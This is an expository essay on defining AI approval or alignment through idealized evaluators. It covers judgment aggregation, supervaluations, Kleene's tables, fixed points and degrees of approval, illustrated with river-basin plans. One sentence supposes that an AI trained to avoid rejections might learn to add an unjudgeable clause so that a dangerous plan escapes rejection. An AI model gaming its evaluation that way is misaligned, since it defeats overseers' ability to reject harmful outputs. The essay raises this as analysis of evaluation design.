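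These figures cover votes on the criteria and on whether a plan meets them all. If the authority also wants to vote on every compound it can form from "safe" and "fair", k is 4 even with only these two criteria. The statements "safe or fair", "safe or unfair", "unsafe or fair" and "unsafe or unfair" can't all be true, but any three can. By the same reasoning, ten independent criteria give a k of 1,024.

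A high enough quota prevents contradictions but does not guarantee consequence closure. Suppose seven of nine evaluators think a plan is safe, seven think it is fair and only five think it is both. Under a quota of seven, the authority accepts that the plan is safe and that it is fair, but accepts neither "safe and fair" nor its negation. It would have to stop its staff from concluding that the plan is safe and fair, even though it has certified each claim separately. Dietrich and List proved that, whenever k is above 2, unanimity is the only uniform quota that always avoids this problem.

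List suggests that people may have to settle for less than full consistency. Requiring more than (k−1)/k of evaluators to approve each statement rules out contradictions among any k or fewer accepted statements, but larger sets may still conflict. That may be good enough for a short checklist, but in a river plan the conflict might be spread over hundreds of irrigation quotas that each look acceptable alone.

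### Counting one approval as enough

Subvaluationism, at the opposite extreme, counts a statement as true if it is true on at least one evaluator's verdicts, and false if it is false on at least one. In the river basin, A, B and N are then both approved and not approved, while C is only approved and D is only not approved. The theory sorts the outputs into the same three groups as supervaluationism, with "both" in place of "neither".

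Subvaluationism fails consequence closure. It counts "A is approved" and "B is approved" as true, but not "A and B are both approved", because no evaluator approves both. It does satisfy a mirror-image condition that List and colleagues call rejection closure. If a rule doesn't accept certain statements, and their negations together entail the negation of another statement, the rule must not accept that other statement either. For instance, a rule that accepts neither "F is safe" nor "F is fair" must not accept "F is safe or fair", which supervaluationism does accept. Their second theorem is that subvaluationism is the only rule that meets the five conditions when rejection closure replaces consequence closure.

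An authority that released every plan subvaluationism counts as approved would be very lax, since a plan would need only one favourable evaluator. But if it withheld every plan subvaluationism counts as not approved, it would release only plan C, as a supervaluationist would.

### Insisting on a definite answer

Both theories give up the idea that every plan simply is or is not approved. Suppose the authority instead requires the overall result to be classical, meaning that every statement is true or false, none is both, and the result is consistent. A classical result satisfies consequence closure and rejection closure. Given the other four conditions, the rule would then have to be both supervaluationism and subvaluationism, which is impossible with more than one evaluator. So no aggregation function meets all the conditions.

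The authority could drop sensitivity and let some evaluators have no influence, but List and colleagues show that it would then have to let a single evaluator decide everything. With three evaluators, avoiding gaps requires that, for each evaluator, either she wins alone or the other two win together. If no evaluator won alone, all three pairs would win, and since no evaluator belongs to all three pairs, the empty group would also win, which is impossible. So some evaluator wins alone, and because she belongs to every winning coalition, the rule accepts exactly what she accepts. The theorem is related to Kenneth Arrow's result that, under certain conditions, the only way to combine people's rankings of three or more options is to adopt one person's ranking.

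List and colleagues compare this dictatorship with epistemicism, the view that one perspective is correct even if nobody knows which. For the river authority, a dictatorship would mean making one evaluator, such as E2, the sole judge. Every plan would then have a definite status, but the choice of E2 would be arbitrary. If there are infinitely many evaluators, the conditions also allow rules without a dictator, but nobody can explicitly construct such a rule, so these rules don't help decide what to release.

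### What a defender of majority could give up

The simplest way to keep majority voting is to vote on fewer statements. Suppose the authority puts only statements such as "plan A is approved" and "plan B is approved" to a vote, and these have no logical connections beyond pairs. Then k is 2, and a simple majority of an odd number of evaluators is both consistent and closed. The authority can release the plans that win such votes without conflicting with the theorems. The contradictions arise when it also votes on the reasons for approval or on compounds of several plans.

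An authority that needs those further statements could drop independence instead. Under a premise-based rule, it takes majority votes on "safe" and "fair" and works out the rest by logic. Plan F then counts as approved, although two of the three evaluators reject it. A court might accept that if it cares about the reasons for its decisions. Under an approval-based definition it is a serious drawback, because E2 and E3 are improved versions of the commissioner and neither would approve the plan.

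The authority could also consider the statements in a fixed order, voting only where earlier results leave the answer open. If it votes first on "F is safe and fair", it rejects that statement. It then accepts "F is safe" and must conclude that F is unfair, although most evaluators think it is fair. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the outcome. In an example from Dietrich and List's work on quotas, a government votes to act against a country and agrees that action is right if and only if the country has weapons of mass destruction. It must then infer that the weapons exist, although most members believe they don't.

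Other rules select the consistent set of verdicts that departs least from the evaluators' own. On the three questions about F, the verdicts of E1, E2 and E3 tie for the smallest departure, so these rules return the original disagreement. *Majority rule in the absence of a majority* (Nehring and Pivato, 2013) proposes that larger majorities should override smaller ones, but here every majority is two to one. Some three-valued logics also drop independence, because they calculate the status of a compound from the statuses of its parts.

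Weighting the evaluators' votes does not avoid the theorem, because none of the five conditions requires equal treatment. Conitzer and colleagues note that AI developers might give more weight to experienced evaluators, or less to those who merely follow others. But if E1 has 40% of the votes and the others have 30% each, "F is safe" and "F is fair" get 70% each while "F is safe and fair" gets 40%, so the contradiction remains. It goes away if E1 has more than half the votes, but then E1 decides everything. Step 5 of the proof shows that, without sensitivity, the first four conditions allow only rules that give each evaluator either a veto or no influence. If the authority also insists on treating all evaluators alike, only unanimity is left, as Dietrich and List showed in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality* (2006). An approval-based definition seems to require equal treatment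 anyway, since nothing in it favours one admissible evaluator over another.

Majority voting is easier to defend when the voters are trying to discover a fact. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is right more often than not and they err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. But independence is hard to get. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models on judgements about how sentences relate to each other, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member because the models' errors were correlated. E1, E2 and E3 are versions of one commissioner and would probably share many of her mistakes. More importantly, under an approval-based definition, alignment consists in approval, so there is no separate fact about plan A for the evaluators to discover by voting.

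### Evaluators along a single line

The remaining condition is unrestricted domain. Majority rule can be consistent if the evaluators disagree in an orderly way. List and colleagues consider cases where one can arrange the perspectives from left to right so that, for every statement, those that accept it are all on one side of those that reject it. With an odd number of perspectives, every majority includes the middle one, so the majority verdicts are the same as that perspective's verdicts and are therefore consistent.

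The compensation series looks like such a case, because E3 stops approving after P30, E1 after P40 and E2 after P55. If the evaluators are lined up in that order, the supporters of any plan are together at one end. A majority approves P0 to P40, which are exactly the plans that E1 approves.

Majority verdicts can still contradict each other on compound sentences. "P35 is approved and P50 is not" is true only on the verdicts of E1, the middle evaluator. A majority accepts that P35 is approved and that P50 is not, but rejects the conjunction, which is the same contradiction as with plan F. To avoid it, the authority would have to take votes only on single plans and derive everything else by logic, which in this series means adopting E1's verdicts.

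List and colleagues call the single line a very demanding condition. They see no reason to expect it when several vague words or several sources of disagreement are involved. The commissioner's evaluators may disagree because they have different information, reason differently or have reflected for different lengths of time.

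## What if an evaluator has no verdict at all?

Supervaluations require every evaluator to judge every output, and List and colleagues make the same assumption in their theorems. But the water commissioner might still have no verdict on plan A after a month's thought.

If the evaluator has no verdict on some outputs, "approved" is a partial predicate. A partial predicate has rules for when it applies and when it doesn't, but some cases fall under neither. Fine gives the example of an invented word, "nice", for whole numbers. Numbers greater than 15 are nice and make up the word's extension. Numbers less than 13 are not nice and make up its anti-extension. The numbers 13, 14 and 15 are in neither. Similarly, the extension of "approved" contains the outputs the evaluator approves, and the anti-extension contains the outputs she rejects. Outputs on which she has no verdict are in neither.

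Scott Soames's *Precis of Understanding Truth* (2002) summarises his 1999 book, which argues that ordinary vague words are partial in this way. His *Rejecting Excluded Middle* (2017) explains how a word like "red" could end up with such a gap. People learn the word by example. They notice that nearly everyone calls certain shades red and certain others not red, and they adopt rules for those shades. These shared rules don't cover the shades in between. For an object of one of those shades, no fact about the language or the object would justify saying that it is red, or that it isn't.

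Speakers can still extend a word like "red" for a conversation. If one of them calls a borderline object red and the others accept this, the object counts as red for the time being, and so does anything that looks the same or redder.

On this account, declining to accept a claim is different from denying it. Someone can decline to call a borderline patch red without saying that it isn't red. Similarly, if the commissioner is silent on plan A, the authority should not record the plan as either approved or rejected.

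### Kleene's tables and reflection that never ends

When some verdicts are missing, the authority needs a way to work out the status of compound statements. Soames uses the strong Kleene tables, named after the logician Stephen Kleene. In these tables, T means true, F means false and U means undefined.

| p | q | p and q | p or q | if p, then q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T |
| T | F | F | T | F |
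| T | U | U | T | U |
| F | T | F | T | T |
| F | F | F | F | T |
| F | U | F | U | T |
| U | T | U | T | T |
| U | F | F | U | U |
| U | U | U | U | U |

"Not p" is false if p is true, true if p is false, and undefined if p is undefined.

Kleene introduced these tables in the 1930s to study mechanical procedures, not vagueness. The procedures test whether a number has some property, and each may answer yes, answer no, or run forever. U marks the cases where the procedure never answers, so it isn't a third answer.

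Suppose one procedure tests p and another tests q. To test "p or q", a person can run both, alternating one step of each. If either returns yes, the answer is yes and the person can stop. If both return no, the answer is no. In all other cases the person waits forever. These results are the "or" column of the table, and the "and" column comes from stopping at the first no instead.

The tables suit an evaluator whose reflection may never settle. Suppose a plan is defined as approved if the commissioner would favour it once further thought would no longer change her mind. She might favour plan A after a year, turn against it after two because of its effect on farmers downstream, and go on changing her mind indefinitely. She would then never reach the settled verdict that the definition requires. Christiano's Hugh avoids this problem because he must give a rating after a few hours, whereas Google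 DeepMind's standard allows unlimited reflection.

Waiting alone cannot show that an evaluator will never reach a stable verdict. If we simulated the commissioner for a thousand years without getting one, she might still reach one later. We might be able to prove that she never will, but a standard result in computer science is that no general method can tell, for every procedure, whether it will eventually stop.

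"Plan A is approved or it is not" is also undefined in this case, since both halves depend on the same reflection. A commissioner who noticed that the sentence is a law of classical logic could accept it without making up her mind about the plan. But she would then be relying on the sentence's form, whereas Kleene's tables use only the verdicts on its parts.

### One unjudgeable clause in a long plan

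Kleene also described weak tables, in which a compound is undefined whenever any of its parts is. They fit a procedure that must finish every part before combining the results. Fine treats the weak and strong tables as extremes. The weak tables assign true or false as rarely as possible, while the strong tables do so whenever every way of filling the gaps in the parts would give the same result.

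Suppose a plan has 1,000 clauses and counts as approved if and only if the commissioner approves all of them. She approves 999 but has no verdict on whether to move a village graveyard out of the flood zone. The plan's approval is undefined on both sets of tables, because it depends on the graveyard clause.

The strong and weak tables give different results if she also rejects a clause that lets a dam run above its safe level. On the strong tables the plan is rejected, because rejecting the dam clause is enough to reject the whole plan, whatever she might think about the graveyard. On the weak tables the verdict on the plan is undefined. Under the weak tables, then, anyone could keep a dangerous plan from being rejected by adding a clause that the commissioner can't judge. An AI trained to avoid rejections might learn to do this without anyone intending it.

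The weak tables make more sense when part of a plan has no clear content. If a misprint has made the figure in a clause on water releases unreadable, the commissioner doesn't yet have a complete plan to judge. The strong tables are better when she understands every clause but can't decide about one of them.

Even on the strong tables, rare silences on single clauses can leave many long plans undefined. Suppose the commissioner has a one in a thousand chance of being silent on each clause, independently of the others, and approves all the rest. A plan of 1,000 clauses then has a 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, chance of being undefined. An authority that judged plans clause by clause could therefore approve few plans even though its commissioner has a verdict on almost every clause.

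### Evaluators who wait for each other

Evaluators can also lack a verdict because they defer to each other. Suppose that becoming wiser makes people more willing to defer, so that two idealized evaluators, G and H, each approve a certain plan only if the other does. The logician Saul Kripke studied a similar circle in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), involving the word "true", which can apply to sentences that contain it, such as "This sentence is true". He gave the word an extension and an anti-extension and built them up in rounds.

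1. At the start, both sets are empty, so "true" does not yet apply or fail to apply to any sentence.
2. The strong Kleene tables give values to as many sentences as they can. "Snow is white" comes out true because its value depends only on snow.
3. Sentences that came out true go into the extension of "true", and sentences that came out false go into the anti-extension.
4. The tables are applied again with these larger sets. The sentence "'Snow is white' is true" now comes out true as well.
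5. The rounds continue until one of them adds nothing new.

Under the strong tables, filling a gap never changes a value a sentence already has. The two sets therefore only grow, and because the collection of sentences is fixed, they eventually stop growing, though this may take infinitely many rounds. Kripke called the result a fixed point. The one reached by starting from empty sets is the least fixed point, because every other fixed point contains it.

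"This sentence is true" has no value at the least fixed point, because it could enter the extension only if it were already there. But if we put it in the extension at the start, we reach a different fixed point, where it is true, and if we put it in the anti-extension, we reach one where it is false. "This sentence is not true" has no value at any fixed point.

The same method works for evaluators, although Kripke did not apply it to them. G and H start with no verdicts, and in each round they follow their rules using the verdicts from the round before.

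| Plan | G's rule | H's rule | Least fixed point | Other fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | approve it on its merits | copy G | both approve | none |
| M | copy H | copy G | both silent | both approve, or both reject |
| L | copy H | take the opposite view to G | both silent | none |

G approves plan J in the first round, H follows in the second, and nothing changes after that. On plan M, G and H each wait for the other. They could consistently both approve it or both reject it, but neither has considered what the plan would do to the river. An authority that released M because both approve it at one fixed point would be relying on two approvals that rest only on each other. The least fixed point is a better choice for an approval-based definition because every verdict there goes back to somebody's own assessment of a plan.

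The construction works only if no rule bases a verdict on another evaluator's silence. Suppose G and H each approve a plan unless the other has rejected it. Both would then approve M in the first round, although nobody has assessed it. Committees run the same risk when they treat a lack of objections as consent. Some rules of this kind have no fixed point. If G copies H, and H approves exactly the plans that G doesn't approve, including those on which G is silent, then every assignment of verdicts breaks one of the rules.

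Soames describes a similar limit on his own theory. He takes Kripke's construction to show that "true" is a partial predicate, though he concedes that some of Kripke's remarks suggest a different interpretation. Treating "true" as partial solves the original paradox. But once speakers can explain that a sentence lacks a value, they can state a stronger version of the paradox that this approach does not solve.

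### What happens to "A or B is approved"

The river authority could also use its three evaluators to define a partial predicate. "Approved" would be true of plan C, which they all approve, and false of plan D, which they all reject. No rule would cover A, B and N. The strong Kleene tables then assign truth values to fewer sentences than supervaluations do.

| Statement | Supervaluations | Strong Kleene |
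|---|---|---|
| A or C is approved | supertrue | true |
| A and D are both approved | superfalse | false |
| A or N is approved | indeterminate | undefined |
| A or B is approved | supertrue | undefined |
| A and B are both approved | superfalse | undefined |
| A is approved or A is not approved | supertrue | undefined |

The two methods never contradict each other, but Kleene's tables don't preserve the penumbral connections, such as the link between A and B. This is Fine's main objection to three-valued logic. He also thinks it obvious that "P and not P" is false even when P is indefinite, but the tables leave it undefined.

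The complaint is justified when the evaluators are split. Each of the three approves A or B, and a calculation that starts from "A is undefined" and "B is undefined" loses that fact. The complaint is weaker when a single commissioner has no verdict on either plan. We could consider every way of filling in her missing verdicts and count as true whatever holds in all of them, as van Fraassen did for names without bearers. "A is approved or A is not approved" would then be true. But "A or B is approved" would be true only if something ruled out her rejecting both, and if her reflection never ends, there may be nothing about her that rules it out.

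Some cases involve both problems. Suppose E2 no longer has a verdict on plan A but still rejects B, while E1 and E3 judge as before. The natural method is to evaluate each compound statement for each evaluator with Kleene's tables, then require unanimity. For E2, "A or B is approved" now joins an undefined statement to a false one, so it is undefined. "A is approved or A is not approved" is also undefined for her, so neither compound is supertrue any longer.

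Soames thinks supervaluationists are wrong about "or". He regards it as a truism that nobody can correctly call "S or R" true without being able to call S true or R true. He also objects that the method presupposes another notion of truth, truth within each precisification, and assumes without justification that classical logic holds there.

His positive argument uses an object, N, midway between red and not red. He assumes that the status of an "or" statement depends only on the status of its parts. There is as much reason to call "N is not red" true as to call "N is red" true, so swapping one for the other inside an "or" statement shouldn't change whether the statement is true. But the swap turns "N is red or N is not red" into "N is red or N is red", which is plainly not established. The argument won't persuade Fine, whose example of the pink and red blob was meant to show that the first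 assumption is false. It does show what an authority would have to believe to use Kleene's tables for splits as well as silences.

Kleene's tables have one clear advantage over supervaluations, which is that a claim that something exists is true only if some particular thing makes it true. The authority therefore never has to accept that there is an approved plan which nobody can name. Suppose that, in the compensation series, a single commissioner approves P0 to P30, rejects P56 to P100 and is silent on the plans in between. "Some plan is approved and the next one is not" is then undefined, since no pair of neighbouring plans makes it true. The premise that one percentage point never matters is also undefined, so nobody can use it to argue from the approval of P0 to the approval of P100, even though the authority doesn't have to call it false.

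A sharp boundary remains between P30, which she approves, and P31, on which she is silent. Soames accepts such boundaries for colour words and explains why nobody can point to one. If a speaker calls a patch red, the word immediately extends to the next patch, which looks exactly the same, so the boundary moves as soon as anyone tries to point to it. This explanation is less convincing for the plans, since anybody can read that one pays 70% of a farm's losses and the next pays 69%.

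Soames also has a reply about penumbral connections. If a man is a borderline case of "bald", then "if he is bald, he would be bald with one hair fewer" is undefined. Soames thinks it sounds true because people confuse it with the true statement that any standard that counts him as bald would also count him as bald with one hair fewer. The same goes for plan A+, which is plan A with a misprint corrected. If the commissioner is silent on both, "if A is approved, A+ is approved" has no value, but the authority can still rely on the fact that A+ meets every reasonable standard that A meets. No such fact supports "A is approved or A is not approved", because a standard may leave plan A unclassified. Soames suggests that this is why people find excluded middle easier to give up than other classical laws.

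### How people describe borderline cases

Fine's remark about "P and not P" can be checked against what people say. Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, showed 149 undergraduates seven pictures of a circle and a square, with the circle closer to the square each time. Each student saw one of four sentences, all contradictions in classical logic, and rated it for every picture on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Two of the sentences were "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square" and the shorter "The circle both is and isn't near the square". The other two said that the circle neither is nor isn't near the square.

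Agreement with the contradiction was low when the circle was clearly far away or clearly near, and highest for the third picture, where the average rating was 4.1. That average understates how strongly individual students agreed, because they differed over which picture was the borderline case. Each student's highest rating averaged 5.3, and the most common was 7. The ratings of 76 students rose to a peak somewhere in the middle and then fell. Only 14 gave every picture a 1, as people would if they thought a contradiction could never be even slightly true.

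One explanation is that "near the square" means something slightly different in each half of the sentence, so the students weren't agreeing to a contradiction. If the phrase changed its meaning the way "you" does when a speaker turns to someone else, the shorter sentences should have received lower ratings, because the phrase occurs in them only once. Ripley found no significant difference. This is a problem for explaining the results by the kind of context-dependence that Soames attributes to vague words. Ripley thinks two other explanations do better. Either context affects how people apply a single meaning, or the contradictions are true in borderline cases. The theory behind the second explanation uses the strong Kleene tables but counts a middling statement as both true and false, instead of neither.

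Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 undergraduates a picture of five men of different heights in a police line-up. The students marked four statements about each man as "true", "false" or "can't tell". The results for the man of middling height (5 feet 11 inches) were as follows.

| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
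| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

Many more students called "he is not tall" false than called "he is tall" true. This supports Soames's distinction, because people seem willing to reject a statement without asserting its opposite. Of the 16 students who called both statements false, 11 accepted "he is tall and not tall". Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that people switch between a strict reading of "tall" (tall on every precisification) and a loose one (tall on at least one). On their account, people normally choose the strict reading because it is more informative. That reading would make "tall and not tall" trivially false, so they switch to the loose one and take the phrase to mean that the man is a borderline case.

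These results count against the claim that everyone finds borderline contradictions obviously false. They are weaker evidence for Kleene's tables. If the students had been following those tables, we would expect them to withhold judgment, but few chose "can't tell" and many agreed. Neither experiment tested statements like "the blob is pink or red", on which Fine's argument mainly depends. An authority also couldn't measure how often its human reviewers have no verdict just by counting "can't tell" answers, since people who see a case as borderline often choose another answer.

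### What attitude an undecided evaluator has

Approval is an attitude, which raises the question of what attitude, if any, an evaluator with no verdict has. Expressivists in moral philosophy face a similar question. They hold that a sentence such as "lying is wrong" primarily expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing something. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, asks what they can say about borderline cases. In an example from Miriam Schoenfield, a father is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for thirty seconds. If "wrong" expresses disapproval, the expressivist has to explain what someone expresses by calling the thirty-second case borderline.

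Gamester points out that a person can be unsure how much cash is in his wallet without thinking that the amount is vague. He argues that to think a question is vague, one must also think that inquiry can't resolve it. Calling thirty seconds a borderline case would then express the view that learning more about the child or the park, or thinking about them for longer, would not settle whether the father may look away.

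The commissioner might leave both the "approve" and "reject" boxes empty for several reasons. She may be unsure about plan A because she hasn't seen the flood records. In that case she lacks information that an idealized evaluator should have, and the authority can show her the records. If she has seen everything and thinks that no further evidence or argument could decide the matter, more inquiry is pointless unless she is mistaken. She might also say that she doesn't mind what happens. Soames reports that speakers often say something similar about borderline colours, such as "call it what you like". But not minding whether people call a patch red is different from not minding whether they flood a valley. A commissioner who really doesn't mind whether the authority carries out plan A finds the plan acceptable, so the authority should probably count her as approving it.

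Expressivists also have to explain how people can be wrong about moral questions. They usually say that admitting you may be wrong means admitting you might judge differently if you were better informed or more coherent. Gamester notes that this allows for moral truths nobody knows yet, but apparently not for truths nobody could ever know. Some expressivists welcome that result. An approval-based definition has much the same structure. If the commissioner already has every improvement the definition requires and still has no verdict, then under that definition there is no better judge who could be right about plan A.

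The commissioner who keeps changing her mind fits this account less well. She never concludes that inquiry can't settle the question, because each new consideration seems to her to settle it. If the authority asks for her view at any moment, it will get a definite answer, with no sign that she will later abandon it.

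## Can an output be approved to a degree?

Supervaluations and Kleene's tables put plans A, B and N in the same middle category, although two of the three evaluators approve A and only one approves B. A degree of approval would preserve this difference. It is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far an output counts as approved, so plan C gets 1, plan D gets 0 and the other outputs get values in between.

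### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

Calling a plan "60% approved" could mean that 60% of admissible evaluators approve it. It could also mean that one evaluator's approval has a strength of 0.6, on a scale like the 0 to 1 rating that Christiano's Hugh gives. Or it could mean that, given what the speaker knows, there is a 60% probability that a particular evaluator would approve the plan.

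In the following example, the share of evaluators who approve a plan differs from the strength of their approval. The evaluators rate three new plans, and each approves any plan she rates at 0.5 or more.

| Plan | E1's rating | E2's rating | E3's rating | Average rating | Share who approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 2/3 |
| S | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1/3 |

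The plans have the same average rating, but everyone approves Q and only E1 approves S. An authority that relied on the average would also have to assume that the evaluators use the scale the same way. In Christiano's bridge example, Arthur's choice changed only because Hugh marked caution differently.

Share and probability can have the same value for different reasons. Two of the three evaluators approve plan A, so its share is 2/3. Now suppose the AI drafts a plan T and predicts a 2/3 chance that all the evaluators approve it and a 1/3 chance that they all reject it. The probability that any given evaluator approves T is then 2/3, but the share who approve it is either 1 or 0, and the authority can find out which by studying the evaluators further. The authority already knows every verdict on plan A, so it has nothing more to learn about that plan's share. A randomly picked evaluator would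 approve A with probability 2/3, but the definition of alignment doesn't involve picking anyone at random.

The river basin table records only approvals and rejections, so the share is the natural degree to start from there.

### Two ways to calculate with degrees

Fuzzy logic starts with degrees for simple statements and calculates the degrees of compounds from them. If v(p) is the degree of a statement p, the usual rules are:

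- v(not p) = 1 − v(p)
- v(p and q) = the smaller of v(p) and v(q)
- v(p or q) = the larger of v(p) and v(q)

The same rules hold in a logic that dates back to the work of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz in the 1920s. *The Problem of Artificial Precision in Theories of Vagueness* (Marra, 2013) uses this logic to study degrees of truth. If the only degrees are 0, 1/2 and 1, and 1/2 stands for "undefined", the rules reproduce Kleene's strong truth tables for "not", "and" and "or".

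The rival approach builds on supervaluations by giving each precisification a weight. The weights add up to 1 and together form what mathematicians call a measure. A statement's degree is the total weight of the precisifications on which it is true. David Lewis in 1970 and Hans Kamp in 1975 suggested degrees of this kind while trying to explain comparative adjectives such as "taller". Williams (2010), in *Degree supervaluational logic*, mostly treats the degree as a simple proportion, so a statement true on 90% of the precisifications has degree 0.9. Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, allow unequal weights.

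Here each evaluator supplies one precisification. If each has a weight of 1/3, the two approaches give these results:

| Statement | Fuzzy rules | Weighted evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| A is approved | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| B is approved | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| N is approved | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A or B is approved | 2/3 | 1 |
| A and B are both approved | 1/3 | 0 |
| A or N is approved | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A and N are both approved | 1/3 | 1/3 |
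| A is approved or A is not approved | 2/3 | 1 |
| A is approved and A is not approved | 1/3 | 0 |

Iacona and Iaquinto prove that weighted degrees obey the laws of probability, so v(p or q) = v(p) + v(q) − v(p and q). For A and B this gives 2/3 + 1/3 − 0 = 1, and for A and N it gives 2/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 2/3.

The two approaches agree about A and N but not about A and B. As Fine argued, rules that depend only on degrees can't treat B and N differently, because B and N have the same degree. Changing the fuzzy rules doesn't help. Łukasiewicz's logic also has a "strong" "or", which adds the two degrees and stops at 1, and a "strong" "and", which adds them, subtracts 1 and stops at 0. These correctly give 1 and 0 for A and B. But they also give 1 and 0 for A and N, although E3 rejects both A and N and E2 approves both.

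The difference can be much larger for a long plan. Suppose a plan has 1,000 clauses, and 1,000 equally weighted admissible evaluators each reject exactly one clause, a different one in each case. Every clause is then approved to degree 0.999, and by the minimum rule so is the statement that all the clauses are approved. If the degree of that statement is instead the proportion of evaluators who approve every clause, it is 0. An authority that used the minimum rule could release a plan as almost perfectly approved when no evaluator approves it.

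The compensation series shows another problem with the fuzzy rules. P35 pays flooded farms more than P50 does, and every evaluator who approves P50 also approves P35. "P50 is approved and P35 is not" should therefore have degree 0, as it does with weighted evaluators. The fuzzy rules give it 1/3, the minimum of P50's degree of approval (1/3) and one minus P35's (1 − 2/3).

Smith (2017), in *Undead argument*, traces complaints of this kind from Fine and Kamp in the 1970s to recent work, and objects that critics keep repeating them despite several rebuttals. Fuzzy logicians can point out that many of the students in Ripley's experiment agreed with borderline contradictions, so a middling degree for "near and not near" may describe ordinary speech quite well. But this doesn't help with plans A and B, where the authority already has the evaluators' verdicts.

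### Edgington's verities

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington reached a similar view by a different route. *Vagueness by degrees* (Edgington 1997) describes "verities", degrees of closeness to clear truth that also behave like probabilities. Williams notes that she mentions weights on precisifications as one way to explain verities, but she doesn't commit herself to that explanation.

Under her rule for "and", the verity of "p and q" is the verity of p multiplied by the conditional verity of q given p, which is the verity q would have if people decided to count p as definitely true. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, illustrates this with two borderline tall men, Tim and Tek, of whom Tim is slightly taller. If people decide that Tek is tall, they must count Tim as tall too, so the conditional verity of "Tim is not tall" given "Tek is tall" is 0, and so is the verity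 of "Tek is tall and Tim is not".

The rule also works for evaluators. If the authority decides to count plan A as approved, it sets aside E3 and keeps E1 and E2. Neither approves B, so the verity of "A and B are both approved" is 2/3 × 0 = 0. One of the two approves N, so the verity of "A and N are both approved" is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

Edgington uses verities to explain the sorites paradox. The shortfall of a statement is 1 minus its verity. In a valid argument, the shortfall of the conclusion can't be greater than the sum of the premises' shortfalls. A long argument can therefore start from premises that are all nearly true and end in a plain falsehood. Ernest Adams had proved the same bound for probabilities in 1966.

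In the compensation series, the premises are that P0 is approved and that, for each of the 100 steps, the earlier plan isn't approved without the later one. With three evaluators, 97 steps have degree 1, and the steps after P30, P40 and P55 have degree 2/3 because one evaluator stops approving at each. These three shortfalls add up to 1, which is just enough for the conclusion, "P100 is approved", to have degree 0. With 100 equally weighted evaluators who each stopped at a different step, every step would have degree 0.99, which would explain why each one seems right on its own.

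Keefe objects that people also believe the general premise that one small step never matters. Its verity is 0, so near-truth can't explain why people find it convincing. Edgington considers the long argument with many separate premises more basic than the short one with a general premise. Keefe replies that people haven't considered most of the separate steps. They accept each step because they already think such a small difference is never enough, which is a reason for accepting the general premise directly.

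She also doubts that verities can guide reasoning as degrees of belief can. People usually have a fair idea of how confident they are in a statement, but how convincing they find a compound statement may be a poor guide to its verity. The river authority can calculate the degree of any compound from its table. Without a table, it would have to rely on its staff's impressions, which are unreliable for the very compounds where the method matters most.

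Another dispute is whether verities are truth values. Edgington says they are not, and suggests that her theory and classical semantics describe the same phenomenon without competing. *Verities and truth-values* argues that the two do compete, because classical semantics conflicts with plausible principles connecting verities and truth values.

### A degree of truth or a degree of acceptance?

Iacona and Iaquinto interpret weighted degrees in two ways. On the alethic (truth-related) interpretation, a degree measures how true a statement is, which they call its "verity", following Edgington. On the epistemic interpretation, it measures how far a person should rationally accept the statement, which they call its "credibility".

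Verity and credibility use the same formula, but verity depends on which precisifications are actually admissible, while credibility depends on which ones people reasonably believe are admissible. Suppose the river authority has good but misleading evidence that a fourth evaluator, who rejects plan A, fits its definition. With equal weights, the credibility of "plan A is approved" is 2/4, while its verity is still 2/3.

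Iacona and Iaquinto leave open whether truth comes in degrees, and they think the case is stronger for the epistemic interpretation, which doesn't require any particular theory of vagueness. An epistemicist can say that plan A either is or isn't aligned, and that people should accept to degree 2/3 that it is. Someone who thinks that vague statements are never true or false can use the same number. Iacona and Iaquinto also argue that credibility explains comparisons that ordinary supervaluationism leaves out. For example, it is more reasonable to call a man of 1.90 metres tall than to call a man of 1.75 metres tall, even if neither statement is supertrue.

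They present ordinary supervaluationism as a special case of their theory, obtained by replacing every degree between 0 and 1 with 0.5. They say that the probabilistic properties survive this change, but the river basin is a counterexample. "A and N are both approved" is true only on E2's verdicts, and "A is approved and N is not" is true only on E1's, so each would get 0.5. Because the two statements can't both be true, the laws of probability say that the degree of their disjunction should be the sum of their degrees, which is 1. But the disjunction is equivalent to "A is approved", which also gets 0.5.

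A degree of approval of this kind is not a score for quality, because it doesn't rank the clear cases. Williamson objected to an earlier version of the idea on the grounds that David can be braver than Saul even though "Saul is brave" is perfectly true. Iacona and Iaquinto reply that one thing can have more of a quality than another without making the corresponding statement truer. In the same way, plan C and a version of C with a misprint corrected both have degree 1, although the corrected version is better.

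It also isn't obvious how confident someone should be that plan A is aligned after learning that its degree is 2/3. Williams considers the view that confidence should match the degree, and so be 2/3. He contrasts this with Hartry Field's view that anyone who is sure a question is indeterminate should completely reject both answers. In a later review, *Nicholas JJ Smith* (Williams 2011), he also mentions the possibility of being disposed to judge the statement true 2/3 of the time and false the rest. All three views are compatible with the same table of degrees, so the authority would need a separate argument before treating 2/3 as a probability in its decisions.

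### Where the weights come from

The weights of 1/3 were an assumption. The result of weighting evaluators equally depends on how the authority counts them, though equal weights may seem justified because its definition doesn't favour any of the three. Suppose "the fullest data" could mean the data available in spring or in autumn, so that E1 splits into two evaluators who both approve plan A. Three out of four evaluators then approve the plan, and its degree rises from 2/3 to 3/4, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

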